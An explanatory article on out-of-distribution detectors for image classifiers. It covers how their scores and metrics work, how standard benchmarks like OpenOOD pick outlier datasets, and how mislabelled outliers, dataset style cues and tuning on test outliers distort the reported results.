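# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors with and without chosen outlier datasets

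## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how they are scored

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The detector gives each picture an outlier score. If the score passes a threshold, the picture goes to a person or some other fallback instead of receiving a class label. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a car that hands control back to the driver when it meets an object absent from its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) covers the same kind of monitor for aircraft that use cameras to help them land.

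Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and a user then uploads a photograph of an airplane. The classifier outputs a probability for "cat" and a probability for "dog", which sum to one, so it cannot answer "neither". Training rewarded the network only for telling cats from dogs. An airplane can easily share a feature that distinguishes one from the other, and the classifier then outputs a confident "cat" instead of probabilities near 50/50. The example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which argues against using a classifier to judge unfamiliar input at all.

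The overconfidence is easy to produce. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They attributed this to the softmax, the function that turns raw outputs into probabilities. Because the softmax uses exponentials, a class whose raw output is only modestly higher than the others can get a probability close to 1.

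### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source and classes as the training data, and OOD data come from some other distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, even in the founding papers, so they wrote their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for detectors. They call a distribution OOD if, for any $\delta < 1$ and $\epsilon > 0$, some region holds more than $\delta$ of its probability and less than $\epsilon$ of the ID probability. In other words, practically all the outliers fall where the training distribution has practically no probability. For example, pictures of cars are OOD for a dataset of labelled animals.

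Two kinds of distribution shift matter here. Covariate shift changes the style, quality or context of the inputs but not their correct class, as in a blurred photograph of a dog or a cartoon cat. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, like the airplane. Covariate shift changes only the distribution of inputs $P(X)$, while semantic shift changes the distribution of classes $P(Y)$ and therefore $P(X)$ as well.

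Researchers disagree about whether images like the blurred dog are outliers. Zhang and colleagues count it as ID, because a good classifier should still label it "dog". Read literally, though, their formal definition would make it OOD if every training photograph was sharp, because the training distribution would then give blurred dogs zero probability. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as its ID data, and includes corrupted and restyled versions of the same classes among the outliers to detect. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) count photographs of skin lesions as OOD when a doctor's ink marks appear beside the lesion, since such marks can make the diagnosis less accurate.

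In their survey, Yang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these choices by defining an input as OOD if the model cannot, or should not, generalise to it. For example, a pet-sorting app should handle blurry images, but a medical classifier should perhaps reject them. This seems the sensible definition, though it means that whether an image is OOD depends on the model's purpose as well as the image. Most research focuses on semantic shift.

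OOD inputs are also divided by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, as a fox would for the cat-dog classifier, while far-OOD inputs, such as the airplane, clearly do not. The use of these terms also varies. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which presented the first version of the benchmark, used "near" for outliers with only semantic shift and "far" for those that also had an obvious change of style. The later version sorts by content for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes: other photographs of objects are near, while digits, textures and scenery are far. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes leave little that is clearly unrelated, Zhang and colleagues sorted the outlier datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. This is practical but circular, because a finding that near-OOD data are harder to detect then follows from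 the sorting.

Outliers that look more like the training data are not always harder to detect. Anthony and colleagues found that one standard detector was much better at telling lesion photographs from clean ones when the ink on them was red than when it was black (by 31.5% in AUROC, the usual measure of separation), although red is closer to the lesions' colour. Across 40 detection methods, most did worse when the foreign object differed in colour from the region the classifier relies on.

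OOD detection overlaps with the older field of anomaly detection but is a different task. An anomaly detector treats all normal data as a single class, so it would learn what pet photographs look like and flag anything else. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that such detectors typically learn from normal examples without class labels. An OOD detector works alongside a classifier that must still tell cats from dogs, and it can use the class labels. A hairless cat may be rare enough in the training photographs to count as an anomaly, but it is not OOD because it comes from the training distribution.

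### Four basic scores

The simplest detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from an already trained network without changing it. For an input image $x$, the network computes a feature vector $\phi(x)$, a list of numbers that summarises the image. From these features it computes the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one raw output per class. Two of the four scores below use the logits and two use the features. A higher score here always means more outlying, although many papers use the opposite convention.

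**Maximum softmax probability.** Hendrycks and Gimpel took the probability of the predicted class as the measure of familiarity:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x), \qquad p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Confidence can still work to some extent as a detection score, even though the noise received 91%, because a detector needs only the order of the scores. If real digits usually receive 98%, then 91% is suspicious.

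**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the probability with

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, and energy also depends on their size. Take the cat-dog classifier with logits (10, 5) for one image and (6, 1) for another. The gap is 5 both times, so both images get a maximum probability of 0.993, but at $T=1$ their energies are about −10.0 and −6.0, and the second image is the more outlying. The exact relation at $T=1$ is

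$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x) + \max_k f_k(x).$$

Ordinary training lowers the energy on the training data, while the largest logit tends to be high there, so the two partly cancel in the softmax score, which loses information. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with a house number from the SVHN dataset. The two images have maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

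**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far the features lie from the nearest class. From the training data they computed the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, which records how much the features usually vary in each direction. The score is

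$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance rescales the distance so that a deviation counts less in directions where the features vary more. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score where the variance is 4, and 16 where the variance is 0.25. An airplane gets a high score if its features are far from both the cat average and the dog average in this rescaled distance. The rescaling may also explain the ink result, because Anthony and colleagues traced colour changes largely to high-variance directions, which the formula gives less weight.

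**Nearest-neighbour distance.** The Mahalanobis formula presumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud in feature space, and Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features failed a statistical test of that assumption. Their score does without it. They scale every feature vector to length 1, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, sort the training vectors by their distance from $z$, and take the distance to the $k$-th closest:

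$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

Two of these formulas have no constant to set. The maximum softmax probability needs only the logits, and the means and covariance in the basic Mahalanobis score come from the training data. The nearest-neighbour score needs a choice of $k$. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, after a validation procedure over ten candidates from 1 to 5,000. The energy score has a temperature $T$, which Liu and colleagues advise leaving at 1, so they call the score parameter-free. But that advice is based on tests with outliers too, in which detection got worse as they raised $T$ as far as 1,000.

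The published Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues also adds two steps to the basic formula. It perturbs each image with a small amount of computed noise and combines distances from several layers of the network. Lee and colleagues tuned the constants for these steps, the noise size and the layer weights, on 1,000 images from each ID-OOD pair (a training dataset and an outlier dataset). With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as outliers, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the basic score detects 54.5% of the outliers and the full version detects 96.4%. Much of a detector's reported performance can therefore depend on its constants, which in the full version were tuned on samples of the outliers it would face.

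### AUROC and FPR95

A detector needs a threshold to turn its score into a decision. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both choose the threshold using only ID data, so that the detector accepts a high share of ID inputs, such as 95%. Two rates then describe how well the detector performs. The detection rate is the share of outliers it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs it flags by mistake. Accuracy is a poor substitute for these rates because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, if one group is far larger than the other, a detector can reach high accuracy by always guessing the larger group.

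Their preferred measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold slides across all values, and the area under it has a simple meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{out}} > S_{\text{in}}).$$

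An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, a test might have four ID inputs that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three outliers that score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are $4 \times 3 = 12$ pairs of one outlier and one ID input. The outliers at 0.7 and 0.9 each score higher than all four ID inputs, which accounts for eight pairs. The outlier at 0.4 scores higher than three ID inputs. The outlier therefore scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

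FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at a single threshold instead. It is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID inputs, accepting three would be 75%, so the threshold must accept all four and sit just above 0.6. The detector then accepts the outlier at 0.4 and rejects the other two, so FPR95 is 1/3.

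AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN, switching from the softmax score to the energy score improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but slightly worsened AUROC, from 0.919 to 0.910. A detector with a good AUROC can also perform poorly at the threshold someone would use. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tested ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, on the same two datasets. ODIN's AUROC was 0.90, but with the threshold set to flag 5% of ID images, it missed 51% of the outliers. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 accounts for how rare outliers are in use, which affects what share of the flagged inputs are real outliers.

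FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ in which class they call positive. The definition above treats ID inputs as positive, as do Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and the first OpenOOD. OpenOOD v1.5 treats outliers as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers, which is a false alarm rate. In the toy test, the threshold would have to drop to 0.4 to catch all three outliers. The ID input at 0.6 would then be flagged too, and the result would be 1/4 instead of 1/3. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions without comment. Lee and colleagues report the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate, which equals 1 minus FPR95 when ID inputs are positive. AUROC is the same whichever class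 is positive, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

The choice of positive class also determines which inputs are used to set the threshold. If ID inputs are positive, the same threshold applies to every outlier dataset, but if outliers are positive, the threshold changes with the dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to the latter because a deployed detector must use one threshold for all inputs.

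Under either convention, the evaluator has to know which test inputs are outliers. In the toy test, the four ID scores were enough to place the threshold just above 0.6, and they would have been enough to estimate the detector's false alarm rate. Computing the AUROC of 11/12 and the FPR95 of 1/3 also required scores for three inputs known to be outliers. Real tests have the same form. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) describes a procedure in which the evaluator mixes an ID test set with an outlier test set, labels each image by the set it came from, and computes both AUROC and FPR95 against those labels.

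## Why benchmarks supply chosen outlier datasets

An evaluator can measure a detection rate only on known outliers. Ideally the rate would cover everything outside the training distribution. But "everything else" has no single detection rate until someone decides how common each kind of outlier is. Suppose a detector for the cat-dog classifier flags 99% of airplanes and 60% of foxes. If nine outliers in ten are airplanes, it catches 95% of outliers, and if nine in ten are foxes, it catches 64%. In symbols, the detection rate at threshold $\tau$ is

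$$P_{x \sim Q}\,(S(x) > \tau),$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of the outliers. Calling an input "out of distribution" rules out some choices of $Q$, but it leaves a vast number open.

The evaluator cannot get around this by sampling from all possible outliers. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) give one reason not to retrain a classifier on outliers, which is that they "can be infinitely many". An evaluator can sample from all possible images by giving every pixel a random colour. Liang and colleagues made a test set this way, and their detector ODIN had an FPR95 of 0.0% on it with a CIFAR-10 classifier. But practically every image drawn this way is coloured static, so the perfect result is little evidence that ODIN can detect foxes. Someone therefore has to choose a narrower sample.

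Outliers taken from a deployed system's inputs would be more realistic, but they arrive only once the system is in use, and a person then has to decide which inputs are outliers. An existing dataset avoids both problems and takes only a download and some computing time to use. When an evaluator tests a CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN, each image's source determines whether it is an outlier, so nobody has to label the 26,032 house numbers in the test set. The source can mislead if the dataset contains images of the training classes. Because the files are public and fixed, two research groups can run different detectors on identical images and attribute the difference in scores to the detectors.

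A bad result on a chosen dataset is also informative, no matter how the evaluator chose the dataset. For example, a detector that accepts house numbers as animals or vehicles has a real weakness. A good result is weaker evidence because it covers only the outliers in the test.

### From the first pairs to ODIN

Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to give the field standard tasks as well as a baseline detector, and they proposed getting outliers by "using images from different datasets". They paired CIFAR-10 with SUN, which contains photographs of 397 kinds of scene. They used several outlier datasets for their classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.99 on uniform noise, 0.96 on handwritten characters and 0.85 on printed ones.

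Liang and colleagues kept this setup for ODIN and tested it on small versions of scene and object photographs as well as noise. ODIN changes the softmax score by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ and shifting every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score. The shift tends to raise the score more for ID images than for outliers, which widens the gap between their scores.

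To choose both constants, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images for each outlier dataset and tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes of pixel shift on them. They kept the values that gave the lowest FPR95 and tested on the remaining images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and cropped photographs from Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) as outliers, FPR95 fell from 34.7% for the plain softmax score to 4.3% for ODIN.

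*Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this procedure yields a separate value of $\varepsilon$ for every outlier dataset in the benchmark. A deployed detector can use only one value, because the source of the next outlier is unknown. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning outliers seemed unimportant, but each published score came from a detector tuned on samples from the same outlier dataset it was then tested on. The same was true of the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues.

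### Training, tuning and testing

Researchers use outlier data to train the network, to tune a detector's constants, and to test the finished detector. ODIN uses it only for tuning and testing, and does not change the network's weights.

Training on outliers became common after Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, showed that it could help with unfamiliar kinds of outlier too. Their method, outlier exposure, adds a second term to the usual training objective:

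$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

The first term falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. The second is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the $K$ classes. For the cat-dog classifier, an output of 50/50 on a training outlier gives a penalty of 0.69, and an output of 98/2 gives 1.97. The constant $\lambda$, which they set to 0.5 for images, controls the weight of this penalty.

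"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web images, after removing those that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. Averaged over the test outliers, AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978. FPR95, here the share of in-distribution (ID) images flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers, fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers closely. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to the same web images got better at detecting emojis.

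The training outliers had to be varied. Noisy copies of training images taught the network to recognise the noise and little else. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, results improved clearly as the number of outlier classes rose from ten to 30, but hardly at all beyond that.

Hendrycks and colleagues also used separate outlier datasets for training, choosing $\lambda$ and testing, so that the test outliers stayed unknown, as they would be in practice. They therefore did not consider their results directly comparable with ODIN's. Separating the three uses matters because each raises different objections. A detector can be trained and tuned without outliers, but measuring its detection rate still requires them.

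### OpenOOD and the current standard pairs

Other researchers used different sets of tests. When Yang and colleagues built the first version of OpenOOD in 2022, they complained that some researchers reported results only on datasets where their methods did well. Scores on some benchmarks had passed 99%, which left little room to show progress, and researchers using the same benchmark could prepare the images differently. OpenOOD put 35 methods into one codebase with nine benchmarks. Four were for OOD detection, and the others came from the neighbouring fields of anomaly detection and open-set recognition.

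The following year Zhang and colleagues released OpenOOD v1.5 to correct three faults that they still saw in the field:

- **Divided terminology.** Work on "OOD detection" and on "open-set recognition" had essentially the same goal, but each group of researchers compared methods on its own benchmarks.
- **Inconsistent datasets.** Their survey of more than 100 papers found no common pattern in which outliers researchers used with a given training dataset.
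- **Leaked test outliers.** Some researchers trained or tuned their detectors on the outliers they then tested on, which makes the results too optimistic.

The first OpenOOD had a leak of its own. Some categories appeared among both the training outliers and the test outliers, so a method that trained on outliers could learn to recognise the very categories it would be tested on. Version 1.5 therefore gives each purpose its own outliers, with no categories in common. These are its standard benchmarks:

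| ID data | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests | Outliers for tuning | Outliers for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out classes | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Same as for CIFAR-10 | Same as for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | The other 800 ImageNet classes |
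| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Same as for ImageNet-200 | None |

ImageNet-1K is the full ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that needs less computing power. Places365 contains photographs of scenes, and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 images that researchers picked by hand. OpenImage-O is a selection from Open Images, a general photo collection. Zhang and colleagues provide no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because they found it hard to collect images that did not overlap with the test sets.

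To tune a post-hoc detector, the OpenOOD software tries a list of values for the detector's constants and keeps those with the best AUROC on the tuning outliers and a small set of ID images. It then uses the same constants on every test dataset. This removes the main problem with ODIN's procedure, but some test outliers still come from the same source as the tuning outliers. On the CIFAR benchmarks, the tuning outliers and one of the test datasets are different images from Tiny ImageNet. On the ImageNet benchmarks, both come from OpenImage-O, again with different images. SVHN, another of the CIFAR tests, comes from a source not used for tuning.

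A shared source may matter more when the network trains on outliers. In the CIFAR benchmarks, the training outliers and the Tiny ImageNet pictures both come from ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, Zhang and colleagues found that outlier exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.803 for the plain softmax score to 0.883, the best of any method. They attributed this to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet. On far-OOD data, outlier exposure raised the AUROC only from 0.778 to 0.814, while a method that used no outliers in training reached 0.884.

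The protocol was still standard in 2026. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a new post-hoc detector on OpenOOD's near and far groups for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. They present it as a method that needs no access to training data, but they chose its two constants from 80 combinations by AUROC on OpenOOD's tuning data, which include outliers. The chosen values differed between networks.

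In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of tuning because it assumes some knowledge of the outliers a detector will encounter. One version of their detector sets its constant using only in-distribution data. But they too report its performance on OpenOOD's chosen outlier datasets, across all four benchmarks.

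### Cross-dataset and class-split tests

All the pairs in the table are cross-dataset tests, in which the classifier learns every class of one dataset and the outliers come from another. In a class-split test, the evaluator trains the classifier on some classes of a single dataset and treats the rest as outliers. For example, the classifier might learn six of CIFAR-10's ten classes, with the other four as outliers. This is the usual design in open-set recognition, and according to Yang and colleagues it is the only difference between that field and OOD detection. The first OpenOOD included four class-split benchmarks, but the standard benchmarks of version 1.5 include none.

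A class split is useful because the normal images and the outliers come from the same source. In a cross-dataset test, a detector may succeed by picking up differences in sharpness, framing or colour that have nothing to do with the objects shown. A class split mostly removes these cues, which can make the task much harder. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and held back the other 20 as outliers. ODIN improved on the softmax score's AUROC from 0.834 to 0.962 on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, but only from 0.766 to 0.778 on the 20 held-back classes.

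Class splits are not always hard, however. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the softmax score on text, its AUROC was 0.75 with five of 20 newsgroup subjects held back, but 0.95 with 12 of 52 news story subjects held back. The difficulty depends on which classes the evaluator holds back, so this design also involves choosing outliers.

Zhang and colleagues object to class splits for a different reason, which is that holding back classes leaves a smaller and simpler classification task, less like the ones classifiers face in practice. With their near-OOD groups, they try to get the benefits of both designs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of web pictures, so an evaluator can train on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and still test on outliers from CIFAR-100 that have nearly the same style.

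## When test outliers are mislabelled, recognisable by their source or already familiar

All of these tests label an image as an outlier or not by its source. If the outlier dataset contains objects from the training classes, those images are mislabelled, which usually makes a detector look worse than it is. Even when every label is right, a detector can do well by recognising the dataset's style, or because the network's earlier training included the supposedly new classes. Both usually make the detector look better than it is.

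### Training classes among the outliers

Everyday pictures that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are hard to collect. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from the training classes, even in the background. They then looked through 400 random images from each of the outlier datasets that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet, leaving out the few unclear cases. These are their results for eight of the datasets:

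| Outlier dataset | Images that show an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With 400 images, the sampling error for the datasets at the top is about five percentage points either way, so the finding that most of Places and Species is mislabelled is fairly secure. SSB-hard, Textures, OpenImage-O and iNaturalist are all in the current OpenOOD benchmarks for ImageNet. SSB-hard's mislabelled share may differ there, because OpenOOD uses 980 categories and Bitterwolf and colleagues checked a version with 1,000. The problem is easy to overlook. Two years later, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still described Places and Textures as rigorously filtered to exclude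 ImageNet's classes.

Some of the overlap is visible in the class names. Places has a "hayfield" class, for example, and ImageNet has a "hay" class. Other overlap is incidental, as when a picture labelled "sky" contains an airplane or one labelled "striped" shows a zebra. Removing classes by name misses these incidental cases. After another group dropped four overlapping categories from Textures, Bitterwolf and colleagues still found that about 20% of the remaining images showed a training class.

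The effect on a score is simple to work out. Let $c$ be the share of the outlier dataset that really shows training classes, and let $a$ be the share of those images that the detector accepts. Then

$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,\text{FPR95}_{\text{true}} + c\,a.$$

A perfect detector would reject every true outlier and accept 95% of the mislabelled images, as it does with other ID images. On Species, where $c$ is 0.57, its measured FPR95 would be 54% instead of 0%. Its AUROC would be about 0.72 instead of 1, because a mislabelled image gets a higher score than a correctly labelled ID image only half the time. Actual detectors may be affected less, since they can miss a zebra that is small or half hidden.

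But a detector that misses the zebra is then scored as correct. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of an image of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer (ViT), a strong type of image classifier, confidently recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class. ResNet-50, an older and weaker network, recognised nothing and had low confidence. The benchmark counted the ViT's answer as an error and ResNet-50's as a success.

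When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images, the ViT's FPR95 on Species fell by 25.6 percentage points with the softmax score and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. On Places it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis score gained more on all four datasets compared, so the mislabelled images had made the difference between the two methods look smaller than it was. Removing them changed the size of this difference more clearly than it changed which method ranked higher. Of the Species images counted as wrongly accepted by one strong detector, over 85% contained a training class.

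To fix this, they built a new dataset, NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects"). They started from 64 candidate classes, most of them taken from Species, and used dictionary definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia to decide whether each was really outside ImageNet. They were strict, for example ruling out the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has an "orangutan" class, even though the scientific name attached to that class refers only to the Bornean species. They then inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses displayed beside it to help them remember ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They removed any image in which a training class was even partly visible, and any they were unsure about.

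Hand-checking seems unavoidable here. An automatic filter good enough to clean a difficult outlier dataset would itself have to be an excellent OOD detector.

On NINCO, many detectors worked better than earlier benchmarks had suggested, but only two improved on the softmax score fairly consistently. One was relative Mahalanobis, a variant of the Mahalanobis score, and the other was a score based on the angle between feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score itself gave the best single result when combined with a pretrained ViT, but often did worse with other networks.

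The averages also hide large differences between classes. The best detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often took for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it took for bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing results for every class. They also tested detectors on simple synthetic images, such as plain black or white ones, and found that several methods that did well on photographs failed. The Mahalanobis score failed more than one of these tests with at least 21 of 26 networks. NINCO removes the labelling errors but is still a chosen sample of outliers.

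### Recognising the dataset instead of the object

A correctly labelled outlier may still be too easy to spot if the detector can use differences in style between the two datasets. *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2020) argued that detecting outliers this way has little practical value. An object classifier should tolerate a change of camera or compression, so a detector that flags such a change raises a false alarm. Ahmed and Courville suspected that the field was "only getting better at distinguishing such idiosyncrasies".

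To show how little the standard tests required, Ahmed and Courville replaced the classifier with a mixture of three Gaussians (bell curves), fitted to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 one colour channel at a time. They flagged images whose pixel values were unlikely under this model, which does not represent shapes or objects. They measured its performance by average precision. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and average precision is its weighted average over all thresholds. A random detector's average precision equals the share of outliers in the test, so it is about 50% when the ID and outlier sets are the same size.

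The mixture reached 96.8% on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, 99.0% on resized ones, and over 99% on two sets of shrunken scene photographs, all from the collection that Liang and colleagues used to test ODIN. It did much worse when the outliers came from the same source as the training data. Ahmed and Courville trained on nine of CIFAR-10's classes and used the tenth as outliers, repeating this for each class. The mixture's average precision was 11.2%, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing, while the softmax score had 34.9% and ODIN, with fixed constants, had 36.6%.

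The mixture did poorly on one cross-dataset test, with an average precision of only 58.1% on cropped pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes. Ahmed and Courville found that most of these crops were patches of nearly uniform colour. Their pixel values have a similar average to CIFAR-10's but vary less, so the mixture assigns them a fairly high likelihood. Another trivial feature, the strength of the edges in each picture, gave about 87.5%.

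In *CSI*, Tack and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the commonly used resized LSUN and ImageNet pictures carried artefacts of a faulty resizing step, and they made corrected versions. A detector could separate the faulty pictures from CIFAR-10 by the artefacts alone. The mixture did better on the resized version of both datasets than on the cropped one, which is consistent with this, though cropping also changes what a picture shows.

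These results establish that a detector could pass by using such cues. They leave open whether the published detectors really do use them, and whether that accounts for the field's progress. (A detector fitted on samples from an outlier dataset can learn its style directly, but the detectors here had no such samples.)

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, set out to answer this by building an outlier dataset with new classes but as little change of style as possible. They drew it from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's 1,000 classes come, so that both sets of pictures went through the same collection process. Then they removed several kinds of doubtful class:

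- **Broader and narrower terms.** "Frozen dessert" had to go because ImageNet has a class for ice cream.
- **Living things.** ImageNet-21K mixes biological categories with everyday ones. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, for example, but the official class hierarchy does not connect the two. They removed every class of organism to avoid this.
- **Classes on the same side of a general boundary.** A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may really have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a new style of "animal" more than a new class.
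- **Lookalikes.** Pictures of violas and violins are hard to tell apart, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet class.

To build ImageNet-OOD, researchers spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another six checking for mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes. They then compared nine detectors on this dataset and on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different photo collection. The table gives the AUROC averaged over 13 networks, with the difference from the maximum softmax probability's AUROC in brackets.

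| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 (+0.055) | 0.795 (−0.003) |
| ViM | 0.889 (+0.043) | 0.798 (0) |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 (+0.033) | 0.805 (+0.007) |
| Energy | 0.876 (+0.030) | 0.799 (+0.001) |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 (+0.012) | 0.807 (+0.009) |
| ReAct | 0.827 (−0.019) | 0.634 (−0.164) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 (−0.086) | 0.648 (−0.150) |
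| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 (−0.086) | 0.593 (−0.205) |

Max-Logit uses the network's largest raw output, or logit, and Max-Cosine uses an angle instead. ViM combines the logits with the features, while ASH-B and ReAct alter the features before computing a score. Five of these methods improve on the 2016 baseline on OpenImage-O, one of them by 5.5 points. No method improves on it by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD, where ASH-B drops from first place to just below the baseline.

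The table alone does not prove that style explained the earlier gains. ImageNet-OOD may contain classes that are harder to tell from ImageNet's, and harder outliers could also shrink the differences between detectors. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore also compared it with ImageNet-R, which has drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet's own classes. They sorted each dataset into 100 groups by similarity to the training images, measured with a separate network that had never trained on ImageNet. Energy, ViM and ReAct were better at flagging the renditions than ImageNet-OOD's new classes at the same degree of similarity, which is more direct evidence that these detectors respond to style.

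When the renditions count as ID and ImageNet-OOD supplies the outliers, every detector does worse than chance. The softmax score has an AUROC of 0.480, energy 0.389 and ViM 0.359. More often than not, these detectors score a drawing of a familiar animal as more of an outlier than a photograph of an unfamiliar object. This is useful for flagging restyled images but a failure for finding new classes.

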